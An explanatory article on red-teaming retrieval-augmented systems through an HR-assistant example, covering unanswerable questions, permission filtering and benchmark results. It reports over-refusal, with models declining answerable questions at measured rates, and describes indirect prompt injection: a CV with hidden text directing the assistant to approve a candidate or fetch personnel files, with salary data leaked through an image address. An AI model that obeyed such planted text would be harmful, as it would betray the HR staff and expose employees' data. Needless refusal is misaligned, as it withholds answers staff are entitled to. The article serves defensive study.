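# Red-teaming retrieval-augmented language systems: unanswerable questions, hidden instructions and document permissions

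## How retrieval-augmented systems work and what the three tests ask

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions from documents that the system looks up when someone asks. The system searches a document collection (the corpus) for text relevant to the question, adds what it finds to the model's input, and has the model write an answer. Without retrieval, a language model can draw only on what it picked up in training, so RAG suits organisations whose facts change often or were never public. They can update an answer by updating a document, without retraining the model, and readers can check the answer against its source.

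Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they joined a text-writing model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. They distinguished two kinds of memory. Parametric knowledge is stored in the model's trained parameters and is hard to inspect or correct, while the index is something people can read, edit or replace with a newer one.

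Organisations that install such a system tend to rely on it to decline to answer when the documents don't contain the answer, ignore instructions inside documents, and withhold information from documents the user isn't allowed to read. Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would to find out whether it meets expectations like these.

A company might give an HR assistant to employees, line managers, HR officers and directors. All four roles use the same interface, and the assistant draws on a single corpus. Everyone may read the staff handbook. Managers may also read appraisals for their own teams. HR officers may read personnel files, sick notes and job applications, and only directors may read the folder on planned redundancies. Job applicants have none of these roles, but the CVs they upload become part of the corpus.

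### One question, from document to screen

When an employee asks a retrieval-augmented system how much notice she must give if she resigns, most of the work behind the answer has already been done. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into an offline phase, which builds the index, and an online phase, which answers questions from it.

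In the offline phase, the system splits each document into passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A second, smaller model (the embedding model) then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors that lie close together. The system stores the vectors in an index built for fast search. Each passage ought to keep a record of who wrote the document and who may read it, but this record is easy to lose during these steps. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists preserving provenance through embedding and search as an open research problem.

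In the online phase, the embedding model converts the employee's question into a vector too, and the retriever looks for the passages nearest to it. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, write the whole process in two lines. For a question q, a corpus D and a chosen number k:

R(q, D) = the k passages d in D with the smallest distance between the vectors of q and d

a = M(R(q, D) ‖ q)

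Here M is the language model, a is the answer, and the double bar means that the system joins the passages and the question into one text. Zeng and colleagues set k to 2 in most of their experiments, and Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10.

Much of what can go wrong comes from what those two lines leave out. The retriever returns k passages whether or not any of them holds the answer, because some passages are always nearest to the question. The formula has no term for the person asking, so a director and a new hire who type the same words get the same passages. Once the system has joined everything into one text, nothing in that text reliably separates what the company wrote from what a stranger wrote. Many designers add a cut-off distance, a permission filter or markers around the passages, but any of these can be missing or badly made.

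The joined text is the context. In a real product it also contains the operator's standing instructions, such as "answer only from company documents". Space is limited, and Palanisamy and colleagues regard this assembly step as an under-explored weak point, because the order of the passages and the cutting of long ones can push out needed evidence. For example, the HR assistant may find the clause on notice periods but lose it when the passage is cut.

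Next the model writes its answer, and the application shows it. Some applications also let the model call tools, for example to run another search or send an email. Many applications turn the model's output into clickable links and embedded images. A browser fetches an embedded image without waiting for a click, and the web address it requests can contain text, which whoever runs the server at that address can read. Displaying an answer is therefore also a possible route for exfiltration, which means moving data out of the system to a place the attacker can read.

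### A policy the corpus lacks

An employee asks how many weeks of paid leave she would get if she adopted a child. The handbook covers maternity and paternity leave but doesn't mention adoption.

This test involves no attack. The tester, who knows the corpus well, plays an ordinary member of staff and controls only the question. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), written by members of Microsoft's AI red team, describes a test by its system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. The scheme covers this case because the actor may be a typical user as well as a scammer.

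The retriever will return the passages on maternity and paternity leave, which are close in subject to the question, so a cut-off distance will probably not exclude them. The language model therefore has to detect that the passages do not answer the question. Its parametric knowledge makes this harder, because it very likely includes many other companies' leave policies.

The tester has planted a gap question, which she knows the corpus cannot answer, so any figure in the reply counts as a failure. It fails even if it matches the law or the company's unwritten practice, because the employee will assume the company has put it in writing. By contrast, Lewis and colleagues counted some unsupported answers as a strength. They reported that on one set of questions their system gave the correct answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it, which systems that could only copy answers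 out of passages could not do. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, but where an answer came from parametric knowledge alone, the HR tester would want a refusal.

A system that declines every question would pass all the gap questions, so the test also needs questions that the handbook does answer. Declining one of these is a mistake, called an unnecessary refusal.

### A CV that carries an instruction

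An applicant uploads a CV whose job history includes an instruction to whatever AI system processes the file, written in text that a human reader will not see. Later, an HR officer asks the assistant to compare the candidates. David C describes nearly the same case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In that example, the hidden text tells a recruiter's system to approve the candidate for interview.

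In indirect prompt injection, someone places an instruction in content that the system will read, and the model follows that instruction instead of its user's or operator's. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that people had previously assumed the attacker was the one typing. They pointed out that an attacker with no access to the system can plant text where a search is likely to pick it up, then wait for someone else to ask a question.

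The applicant controls one document, but she does not control the question or the model, and she cannot see the answer. An insider can mount much the same attack. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an untrusted employee saves a document to a shared drive and that a colleague later asks the assistant about its subject. The paper also tested Microsoft's Copilot with a false sales report that contained no instruction. That attack failed because Copilot presented the false report beside the genuine one, with links to both. A reader may still catch a false document, but an instruction can change what the reader gets to see.

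It is hard to say which component should stop this. A database can be designed to keep commands and data apart, but according to David C, a language model has no such boundary inside its input and only predicts the next piece of text. The company can take only partial measures: screening uploads, marking the passages as data, choosing a model trained to give those passages less authority, and limiting what links, images and tools the assistant can use.

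The hidden-instruction test counts a failure when the attacker's goal is achieved, and the tester must define that goal beforehand. Getting a weak candidate recommended and leaking salary data are different goals and will have different success rates. The rate also depends on where the test begins. For the attack to work, the retriever must return the planted passage, the model must follow it, and the resulting action must not be blocked. If the retriever returned the CV containing the passage for one relevant question in five, and the model followed the instruction half the time it saw it, the model would follow the instruction in 10% of cases, before accounting for any blocked actions. An experiment that puts the passage straight into the context would give a rate of 50%, because it measures only how often the model follows an instruction it has seen.

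### A file the employee may not read

An ordinary employee asks whether her office is on the redundancy list. She has a genuine account and can ask as many questions as she likes, but she controls only their wording. The assistant should behave the same way whether she is probing the system or merely worried.

The company can enforce document permissions in the retriever by pre-filtering or post-filtering. Pre-filtering removes the passages the user may not read, then ranks the rest. Post-filtering fetches the top k passages, then discards any the user may not read. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats access control as a defence layer separate from the language model. That seems right, since instructing the model not to reveal a passage is a poor substitute for withholding the passage from it.

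The system fails if it quotes the file, paraphrases it or confirms that it exists. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) separates attacks that extract content from attacks that only establish whether a document is in the corpus. If a folder is named after an office closure, confirming that it exists reveals most of the secret. The user should get the same reply she would get if the folder did not exist.

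So this is a gap question for her but an answerable one for a director. A tester who writes a single list of "unanswerable" questions for all four roles will mislabel some of them. When the filter works, it also leaves the model with a pointed question and only a few irrelevant passages. If the model guesses that no redundancies are planned, nothing has leaked, but an employee has received what looks like an official denial.

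### The confused deputy

Every permission check can pass and the protection can still fail. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of how this happens. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. Hardy's example is a compiler (a program that translates other programs) on a commercial time-sharing machine. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the file. Hardy concluded that the compiler acted for two parties, with authority from each, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using.

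One way the HR assistant can become a confused deputy is by searching the corpus under its own account, which can read everything. When an employee asks about redundancies, the search then uses the assistant's permissions instead of hers. This is almost exactly the problem with Hardy's compiler, and filtering results by the user's permissions fixes it.

The filter does not prevent the attack through the CV. The assistant is correctly running with the HR officer's permissions when the applicant's instruction enters the context, so if the model follows the instruction and looks up personnel files, the filter allows it. If the answer then includes an image whose address contains a salary figure, the officer's browser sends the figure out when it loads the image. The applicant has no account to restrict. Hardy mentions this variant only in passing. He writes that whoever runs a program lends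 it their authority, and calls this the tool of Trojan horses. Researchers have since found similar attacks in products in use.

A company could therefore test all four roles against every restricted file, find no leaks, and still expose the files to a job applicant. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, and that a model given private information may reveal it. David C relays a similar design rule that a model processing material from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's. Under that rule, the assistant could summarise a CV but could not open personnel files in the same session. The rule is sound, but it limits the assistant's ability to combine many people's documents, which is why the company bought it.

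### Searching for failures and estimating rates

A benchmark measures how often a system fails on a fixed set of test cases. Red-teamers look for failures and adapt their approach to what they find. Bullwinkel and colleagues, drawing on more than 80 red-teaming operations, argue that the two methods are distinct and that each helps the other. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but they can measure only kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of. Red-teaming takes far more human effort but can uncover new kinds of harm, which later benchmarks may then include.

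One successful hidden instruction proves that the HR assistant can fail in that way, but not how often it would. Running the same attack many times gives a failure rate for that attack. Testing a fixed set of 500 hidden instructions gives a failure rate for only those 500, and an applicant could use a different one.

The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) from NIST, the US standards body, distinguishes model testing, which confirms claimed capabilities, from red-teaming, which stress-tests applications, and field testing, which studies how people use a system in ordinary life. NIST (2025) reported on a pilot that combined all three. Field testing would show how often staff ask about policies that the handbook lacks, which benchmarks and red-teaming cannot measure.

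A fixed set of test cases works fairly well for unanswerable questions, because an employee who asks about adoption leave is not trying to get round the refusal. It works badly for hidden instructions, because attackers can read about a defence and write different instructions. For restricted files the target is zero leaks, so a single confirmed leak is a defect to repair. The leak rate mainly indicates how soon an employee would come across a leak by accident.

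## Formal arguments about refusal, hidden instructions and access control

Unlike a fixed set of test cases, a formal argument covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has written yet. Applying the argument to a real system requires checking that the system satisfies those assumptions. Of the HR department's three expectations, the one about document permissions comes closest to having a guarantee.

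### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a marker gives the HR assistant 1 point for a right answer, takes away k points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for declining. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − k(1 − p) = p(k + 1) − k

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses k points and declining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the probability of being right, p, is above k/(k + 1). The two choices tie when p equals that threshold. With k = 4, one wrong answer cancels four right ones and the threshold is 0.8. An assistant that is 70% sure would lose half a point on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure would gain half a point. With k = 0, the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right beats declining.

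Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this rule to criticise how researchers score language models. They start from a confidence threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is the same formula rearranged. (They print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who tune a model to do well on them teach it to guess. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess still scores at least as well as a refusal when the search finds nothing convincing.

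A small penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. Their scores per 100 questions under different penalties are as follows.

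| Penalty k | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 4 | −276 | −82 |

The newer model scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points. At k = 4, both models would have scored higher by declining every question. A company has to choose k itself, based on how much harm a wrong answer does. A wrong notice period probably deserves a higher penalty than wrong canteen hours.

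### What the model must know about itself

The derivation takes p as given. Kalai and colleagues treat the test-taker's beliefs as a probability distribution over possible answer keys and assume the test-taker knows how answers are marked. A real model may have no usable estimate of p, or may have one and not act on it.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether 12 versions of four small open models abstained more when the prompt stated a higher confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, though abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, when a higher threshold should have increased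 it. Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they didn't have to estimate it. Their response to the threshold was then 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it exactly). A high refusal rate can therefore result from a prompt's wording, without the model weighing its confidence.

Larger models do somewhat better. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., *Nature*, 2026), four leading models from late 2025 all declined more often as the stated threshold rose. At penalties of 3 and 9, they all still scored below zero, so they were answering questions they should have declined. Some models may also have a usable confidence signal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the measured confidence of one model, Gemma 27B, predicted when it would abstain. With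 no threshold stated, however, it abstained only when its confidence fell below about 39%. That cut-off suits a penalty of about 0.6, which is very lenient for an HR department.

A company could have ordinary code, instead of the model, decide whether to answer by comparing a confidence score with the threshold. Moon tried this too, after adjusting the scores to match how often answers were right. The share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9, as it must when code applies the rule. But when Moon worked out the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the result at 0.75 was worse than declining every question. An HR department would need marked examples of the questions its own staff ask to adjust the scores.

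It would also have to decide what "right" means. On the adoption-leave question, a model might be 95% sure of the legal entitlement, and correct. Under the rule with k = 4, it should then answer, although the tester included this as a gap question and wants a refusal. For a retrieval system, p has to be the probability that the passages support the answer. Moon's questions test recall without documents, so scores adjusted on them would not measure that probability.

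### One stream of tokens

A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for each possible next token:

P(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token n)

That sequence contains the operator's instructions, the applicant's CV and the HR officer's question. Products usually insert markers to show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model learned in training how much weight to give them. No step in the calculation checks who wrote a token and prevents it from acting as a command. Training can make a model much less likely to obey a sentence in a CV, but it does not guarantee that the model won't.

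In ordinary language, the same sentence can be information in one case and an instruction in another, so a firm boundary between the two is hard to draw even in theory. For example, a staff handbook may say to send a form to payroll by the 20th. The assistant should relay this to an employee without sending anything itself, but an HR officer might ask it to carry out the steps in the same passage.

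Knowing what a sentence asks for isn't enough to decide whether an assistant should comply. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that a manager's email asking for a project's revenue and an attacker's email asking for the same figure may look alike to an assistant. The emails differ in who is asking, and the text is poor evidence of that because the attacker writes it.

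### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

Many programs use the language SQL to give commands to databases. In SQL injection, a program inserts a visitor's text from a web form into an SQL command, and the database runs part of that text. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The program sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as values for the blanks, so the text can't change the command itself.

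David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, accepts the resemblance but thinks it misleads security staff into expecting the same kind of fix. A prompt has no blanks that the model must treat as values. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model. He is right to say "may", because his argument shows that present models lack a guarantee, not that every attack works or that nobody could ever build a model with a real boundary. Trade coverage largely agreed with him. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) carried advice to assume that instructions can be overridden and to enforce authorisation outside the model.

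Six months earlier, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) had used the same contrast against people who argue that a defence which works 99% of the time is good enough. He replied that parameterised queries protect him completely when he applies them correctly, and that if he makes a mistake he can fix it and be fully protected again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, which supports his argument. However, real attempts are not independent, and only experiments can show how strong a particular defence is.

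The comparison works better for the whole application than for the model inside it. An application can set its sequence of actions based on the user's request, before it reads any documents. In CaMeL, one such design that Bhatt and colleagues discuss, retrieved text cannot alter the planned steps. This is quite close to a parameterised query and has a similar limit. A fixed plan can still carry bad content, just as a database will store a false value in the right field. The CV could still distort the comparison of candidates, and Bhatt and colleagues argue that a confidential figure could still leak in a reply that the plan allows.

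### Voting across passages

Another approach can protect the answer itself, if the answer is short. The model answers the question once for each passage, seeing only that passage, and ordinary code counts the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

Suppose the retriever returns ten passages about how much notice an employee must give. Seven lead to "four weeks" and three to "eight weeks", a margin of 4 votes. Because the retriever returns a fixed number of passages, each planted passage replaces a genuine one. At worst, this turns a vote for "four weeks" into a vote for "eight weeks", which cuts the margin by 2. So m planted passages can cut the margin by at most 2m and cannot change the winner if the original margin is greater than 2m.

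One planted passage could turn 7 to 3 into 6 to 4, and "four weeks" would still win. Two could produce a 5 to 5 tie, and three could reverse the result. The vote therefore comes with a certificate (a proof covering this particular answer) against one planted passage. The company sees only the final vote, which may already include a planted passage. But if it knows that at most one passage is planted, it can conclude from a 7 to 3 vote that "four weeks" would have won without it.

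The difficult part is knowing that "at most one" passage is planted. The number m counts passages, and the system may split one long document into several. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, note that a planted text must be retrieved and must then mislead the model. Voting forces the attacker to do both several times, but this is easy for an employee who can save any number of files to a shared drive. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, since seven copies of an old handbook will outvote the current one.

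Voting has a more basic problem with an HR corpus, where often only one clause answers the question. The other nine passages then produce "not stated". If the code counts those as votes, the assistant declines a question that the handbook answers. If the code ignores them, the genuine answer wins 1 to 0, and a single planted passage can tie the vote or displace the genuine passage. Voting works best when many independent documents repeat the same fact, which is rare for company policies.

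The scheme doesn't work for long answers, because the code counts matching answers and two good summaries of a parental-leave policy will rarely match word for word. A model could merge the summaries, but text influenced by a planted passage would then be in the same context as the rest and could affect the whole answer.

Tool calls add a further problem, because a vote cannot undo an email the assistant has already sent. The code could hold back every action until the vote is complete, which would work for a choice such as "approve" or "reject". But an email also needs a recipient and a message, which are free text again, and a search may bring new planted passages into the context after the vote.

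### An output that does not depend on unreadable files

Access control allows a much stronger requirement. Write D(u) for the documents in corpus D that user u may read, and let D′ be a second version of the corpus. For every question q, the system should satisfy

if D(u) = D′(u), then Output(q, u, D) = Output(q, u, D′)

The requirement means that the company can add, edit or delete anything this user may not read without changing what she gets from the system. If the system's output is partly random, the probability of each output must stay the same. "Output" means everything she can observe, including citations, error messages and, strictly, response time. The system therefore breaks the requirement even if adding a restricted file only changes its reply from "the handbook doesn't mention this" to "I can't discuss this".

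A deterministic check before generation can meet the requirement. If ordinary code chooses passages using only the documents in D(u), the model receives the same context whether the corpus is D or D′, so its output probabilities are also the same. The proof doesn't depend on the model being obedient or hard to trick.

An instruction to keep a passage secret leaves that passage in the context, so the model's input differs between D and D′. The requirement then holds only if the model produces identical output probabilities for every possible version of the restricted file, which no amount of testing could establish. A model that obeys the instruction can still violate the requirement. If a user asks about an office closure, it may politely decline because the restricted passage mentions one, when without that passage it would have said that the documents don't cover the subject. Scanning the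 finished answer has a related weakness because, as Bhatt and colleagues point out, tools that look for sensitive content can't detect whether a reply draws on data that this particular user may not see.

The guarantee still depends on the permission lists, which Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge can be wrong. If someone has accidentally shared the redundancy folder with all staff, a filter that works correctly will still let all staff retrieve its contents. The guarantee also requires that no other part of the system contain restricted content. If the company fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on personnel files, the model itself depends on those files, and filtering passages won't help. Bhatt and colleagues would give such a model only to users who are allowed to read every document used in the fine-tuning.

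### Why the order of filtering matters

Pre-filtering and post-filtering both keep restricted passages away from the model. Only pre-filtering fully meets the requirement, because post-filtering removes restricted passages after they have already been ranked against the others for places in the top k.

Suppose an ordinary employee asks a system with k set to 5 how the company calculates redundancy pay, which the handbook explains. The retriever ranks the whole corpus like this.

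| Rank | Passage | May the employee read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Four passages from the directors' redundancy folder | No |
| 5 | Handbook: general advice on leaving the company | Yes |
| 6 | Handbook: how to calculate redundancy pay | Yes |

Post-filtering fetches the first five passages and removes four of them. The model receives only the general advice, which doesn't answer the question, so it declines. Declining is correct given what the model received, but the refusal was unnecessary, because the passage the employee needed was in sixth place and the retriever never fetched it. Pre-filtering would have put that passage second.

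Suppose the directors delete their folder. Under post-filtering, the pay clause moves up to second place and the assistant answers the question. The employee's output has changed because of documents she may not read, which the requirement forbids. No restricted text has reached her, but if the assistant answers questions about holidays and pensions but not redundancy, she may infer that restricted documents about redundancy exist. Experiments are needed to measure how often filter position causes leaks in real systems.

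Fetching 50 passages before filtering would make the problem rarer. If the system kept fetching until it had five readable passages, an exact search would return the same five as pre-filtering. It might take noticeably longer when many restricted passages ranked above the readable ones, and an attentive user could learn something about them from the delay.

### Conversations with several people

Checking one person's permissions is not enough when several people will see the answer. Bhatt and colleagues propose that the system check the permissions of everyone involved before any content enters the model's context. They all work at Microsoft, which sells a fine-tuning product built on the same principle, but their argument doesn't depend on the product.

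Suppose a director, an HR officer and a line manager share a conversation with the assistant about a reorganisation. Each of them may read files that are closed to the other two, and all three may read the handbook. If the assistant used only the permissions of whoever asked, a question from the director could put the redundancy plans on the other two screens. Under the rule, the assistant may use only

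D(director) ∩ D(officer) ∩ D(manager)

which here is the handbook. The three of them can read most of the company's staff records between them, and in this conversation the assistant can use none of those records. That will annoy them, but it is the right result. The system also has to consider people who join later, because a new participant who can scroll up will see answers that it cleared for a smaller group.

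Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception when an assistant drafts a reply for its user to review. If the recipient is not allowed to read a relevant document, the assistant can ask the user for explicit consent to use it. Approving the finished draft is not a safe substitute, because a hidden instruction can make the model disguise a confidential figure as an innocent detail that the user won't notice. The request should therefore name the document.

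The rule does not stop the attack through the applicant's CV, because the HR officer is the only participant when she asks for a comparison of candidates. The company could stop this attack by counting the author of every retrieved passage as a participant. But no applicant may read another applicant's CV, so the assistant could no longer compare the candidates.

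## Experiments on questions the documents cannot answer

A permission filter can guarantee that a restricted file stays out of the context, but nothing comparable ensures that a model will decline to answer when the documents don't contain the answer. Researchers therefore have to measure how often it declines, using questions they know the documents don't answer. Such questions take some care to write.

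Researchers were testing programs on unanswerable questions before RAG existed. In 2018, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang published SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which the accompanying paragraph did not answer some of the questions and a program was supposed to abstain from those. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues note in *RefusalBench* (2025) that people wrote these questions to fool the programs. Joren, Zhang and colleagues later applied the idea to retrieval in *Sufficient Context* (2025), where they call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question. According to Setiawan's summary in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), they found that strong models often made up an answer instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient.

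### Four ways to make a question unanswerable

A tester can make a question unanswerable by removing the fact that answers it from the corpus. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) automates this method. A language model breaks the source documents into single facts and writes a question and answer for each one. Software then discards pairs that resemble each other, so that no remaining pair should reveal another's answer. For each question, the system can search every pair except that question's own. In a demonstration with facts about spaceflight, a model was asked which Apollo mission lasted longest. The retrieved pairs included facts about Apollo 11 and a Space Shuttle flight, but none contained the answer. The model replied "Apollo 17", which is correct but counts as a failure because the retrieved pairs didn't support it.

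In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) used three existing question sets that mark which passages support each answer. For 400 questions from each set, they deleted those passages from the corpus. The equivalent for the HR assistant would be to delete the clause on notice periods, leave everything else about resigning, and then ask about notice. This method has a weakness, because a second document may repeat the deleted fact. With a conventional retriever, the system still answered 10.5% of the questions correctly, and it is unclear from that figure alone whether those answers came from the model's parametric knowledge or from a surviving passage.

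Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, skip the retriever because checking a whole corpus for an answer would take a lot of extra work. They give the model only passages labelled as not relevant, or at most one that is partly relevant. Their test therefore covers the model's behaviour with a given context but not retrieval.

Muhamed and colleagues start with a question that the passages supplied with it answer, then damage the question or the passages. They use 176 kinds of alteration, in six groups.

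| Defect | What it might look like in the HR corpus |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question is about "the transfer allowance", and the handbook has two |
| Contradiction | One passage gives four weeks' notice and another gives eight |
| Missing information | The leave policy no longer includes the number of weeks |
| False premise | The question is about leave at an office the company doesn't have |
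| Wrong level of detail | The question is about average pay, and the passages give two people's salaries |
| Opinion or forecast | The question is which pension plan is nicer |

Each alteration comes in three intensities. At low intensity, a careful reader can still work out the answer, so the tested model should give it. At medium and high intensity, the tested model should refuse. Language models wrote the alterations, and an item entered the benchmark only if every checking model approved it. A human expert reviewed a sample and approved 93.1% of the single-document items and 88.3% of the multi-document items.

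Some questions need several facts, and the corpus may hold only some of them. An employee might ask how much notice the head of the Leeds office has to give. The staff directory gives her grade, but the table of notice periods omits that grade. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built 3,048 questions, called CRUMQs, on this principle. They collected recent articles from outside the corpus and had a model write questions that combined two to six pieces of text, at least one of them from an outside article. For each question, they then retrieved the ten most relevant passages from the corpus and had a model confirm that these did not answer it.

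Published questions go stale, because developers may train on them, knowingly or not. Muhamed and colleagues put this as a bound. Let Δ be the largest gap that has opened between a model's score on questions like the original ones and the score the test ought to be measuring now. Then

error of a fixed test ≤ sampling error + Δ

Enlarging a fixed test reduces its sampling error but does not change Δ. They propose generating new items for every round, which works unless a model has learned the 176 alterations themselves, a risk they acknowledge. An HR department can avoid the problem more easily by writing new questions about its own handbook, since no model will have been trained on them.

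### Missed and unnecessary refusals

A missed refusal is an answer to a question that the system should have declined. An unnecessary refusal is the opposite error. A tester measures them on separate sets of questions:

missed refusal rate = unanswerable questions answered / unanswerable questions asked

unnecessary refusal rate = answerable questions declined / answerable questions asked

*Beyond Top-K* (2026) compares several retrieval systems on 51 questions about a document, including five that the document doesn't answer. There are far too few questions to rank the systems, but the results show why one rate isn't enough. The top row of the table is hypothetical.

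| System | Answered, of 5 unanswerable | Declined, of 46 answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Declines everything | 0 | 46 |
| Model runs its own repeated searches | 0 | 8 |
| Literal text search | 0 | 0 |
| Search by vectors | 4 | 11 |

Judged only on the five unanswerable questions, the top three systems are all perfect, even though one of them is useless. The vector search does badly on both answerable and unanswerable questions, so its many refusals don't show that it can tell them apart. The table also omits a third error, wrong answers to answerable questions, which a full test must count.

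The share of unanswerable questions matters as much as the error rates. Suppose staff ask the HR assistant 1,000 questions, 50 of which the corpus can't answer, and the assistant answers 10% of the unanswerable questions and declines 10% of the answerable ones. It then wrongly answers 5 questions and needlessly declines 95. About two thirds of the 140 times it says "the documents don't cover this", it is mistaken, and staff would soon stop believing it. Whether this loss of trust is worse than five invented policies depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, which also sets the answering threshold.

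### Results on the models of 2025

Muhamed and colleagues released RefusalBench in October 2025 after testing more than 30 model variants, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova models. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy with a single document, at 73.0%. With ten passages, its accuracy dropped to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 47.4%.

The other 52.6% can include refusals by DeepSeek-R1, because a refusal counted as correct only if the model also named the right defect. Models tended to say that information was missing, whatever the actual defect was. An employee who gets a refusal for a slightly wrong reason has still avoided a false answer. Models also handled missing information best, and that is the defect in the question about adoption leave. They hardly ever recognised a wrong level of detail.

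A low rate of missed refusals can be misleading on its own. On single documents, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also declined over 60% of the answerable questions. The answerable questions appear to be the low-intensity items, each with a small flaw that a careful reader can see past, so GPT-4o would probably decline fewer questions about an undamaged handbook. Other models declined fewer answerable questions but missed more refusals. Across the models tested on single documents, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, and the models that missed few refusals mostly declined too many answerable questions.

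On Liu and colleagues' multi-step questions, the judging model rated between 23% and 28% of responses from the newer models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o as acceptable, and acceptability fell as the number of steps rose. Declining to answer was not enough to make a response acceptable. One set-up with GPT-4o left 80% of the questions unanswered, but only 29% of its responses were acceptable. Overall, the systems' responses were acceptable more often on simpler out-of-corpus questions, which Liu and colleagues had generated from the same collections with an earlier method. A test made up only of simple gap questions could therefore make the HR assistant look better than it is.

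### Results from 2026

Newer models don't show GPT-4o's extreme caution, but they still answer many questions they should decline. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports both how often systems decline unanswerable questions and how often they attempt answerable ones. Its unanswerable questions come from web pages published after a cut-off date. The table gives results for a system that searches once and for one that can search repeatedly.

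| Model | Unanswerable declined, one search | Answerable attempted, one search | Unanswerable declined, repeated search | Answerable attempted, repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 78.7% | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 73.7% | 96.0% | 62.0% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 95.1% | 66.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% | 52.7% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 59.0% | 98.0% | 42.0% | 99.0% |

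With one search, GPT-5 mini declined only 2.4% of the answerable questions, but it also failed to decline about 30% of the unanswerable ones. Some of that 30% may not be invented answers, since across models, 13.8% of single-search responses to unanswerable questions denied the question's premise instead. The HR assistant, for example, might say "the company doesn't offer adoption leave". This is arguably worse than a vague answer, because the policy could exist even if the handbook doesn't mention it.

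Some models still refuse too often. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) gives an unnecessary refusal rate of 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over Japanese and English, against 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 was also among the best at declining when it should. Its unnecessary refusal rate in English was 37.0%, more than double its rate in Japanese, so a company with staff in several countries can't assume that results in one language apply to others.

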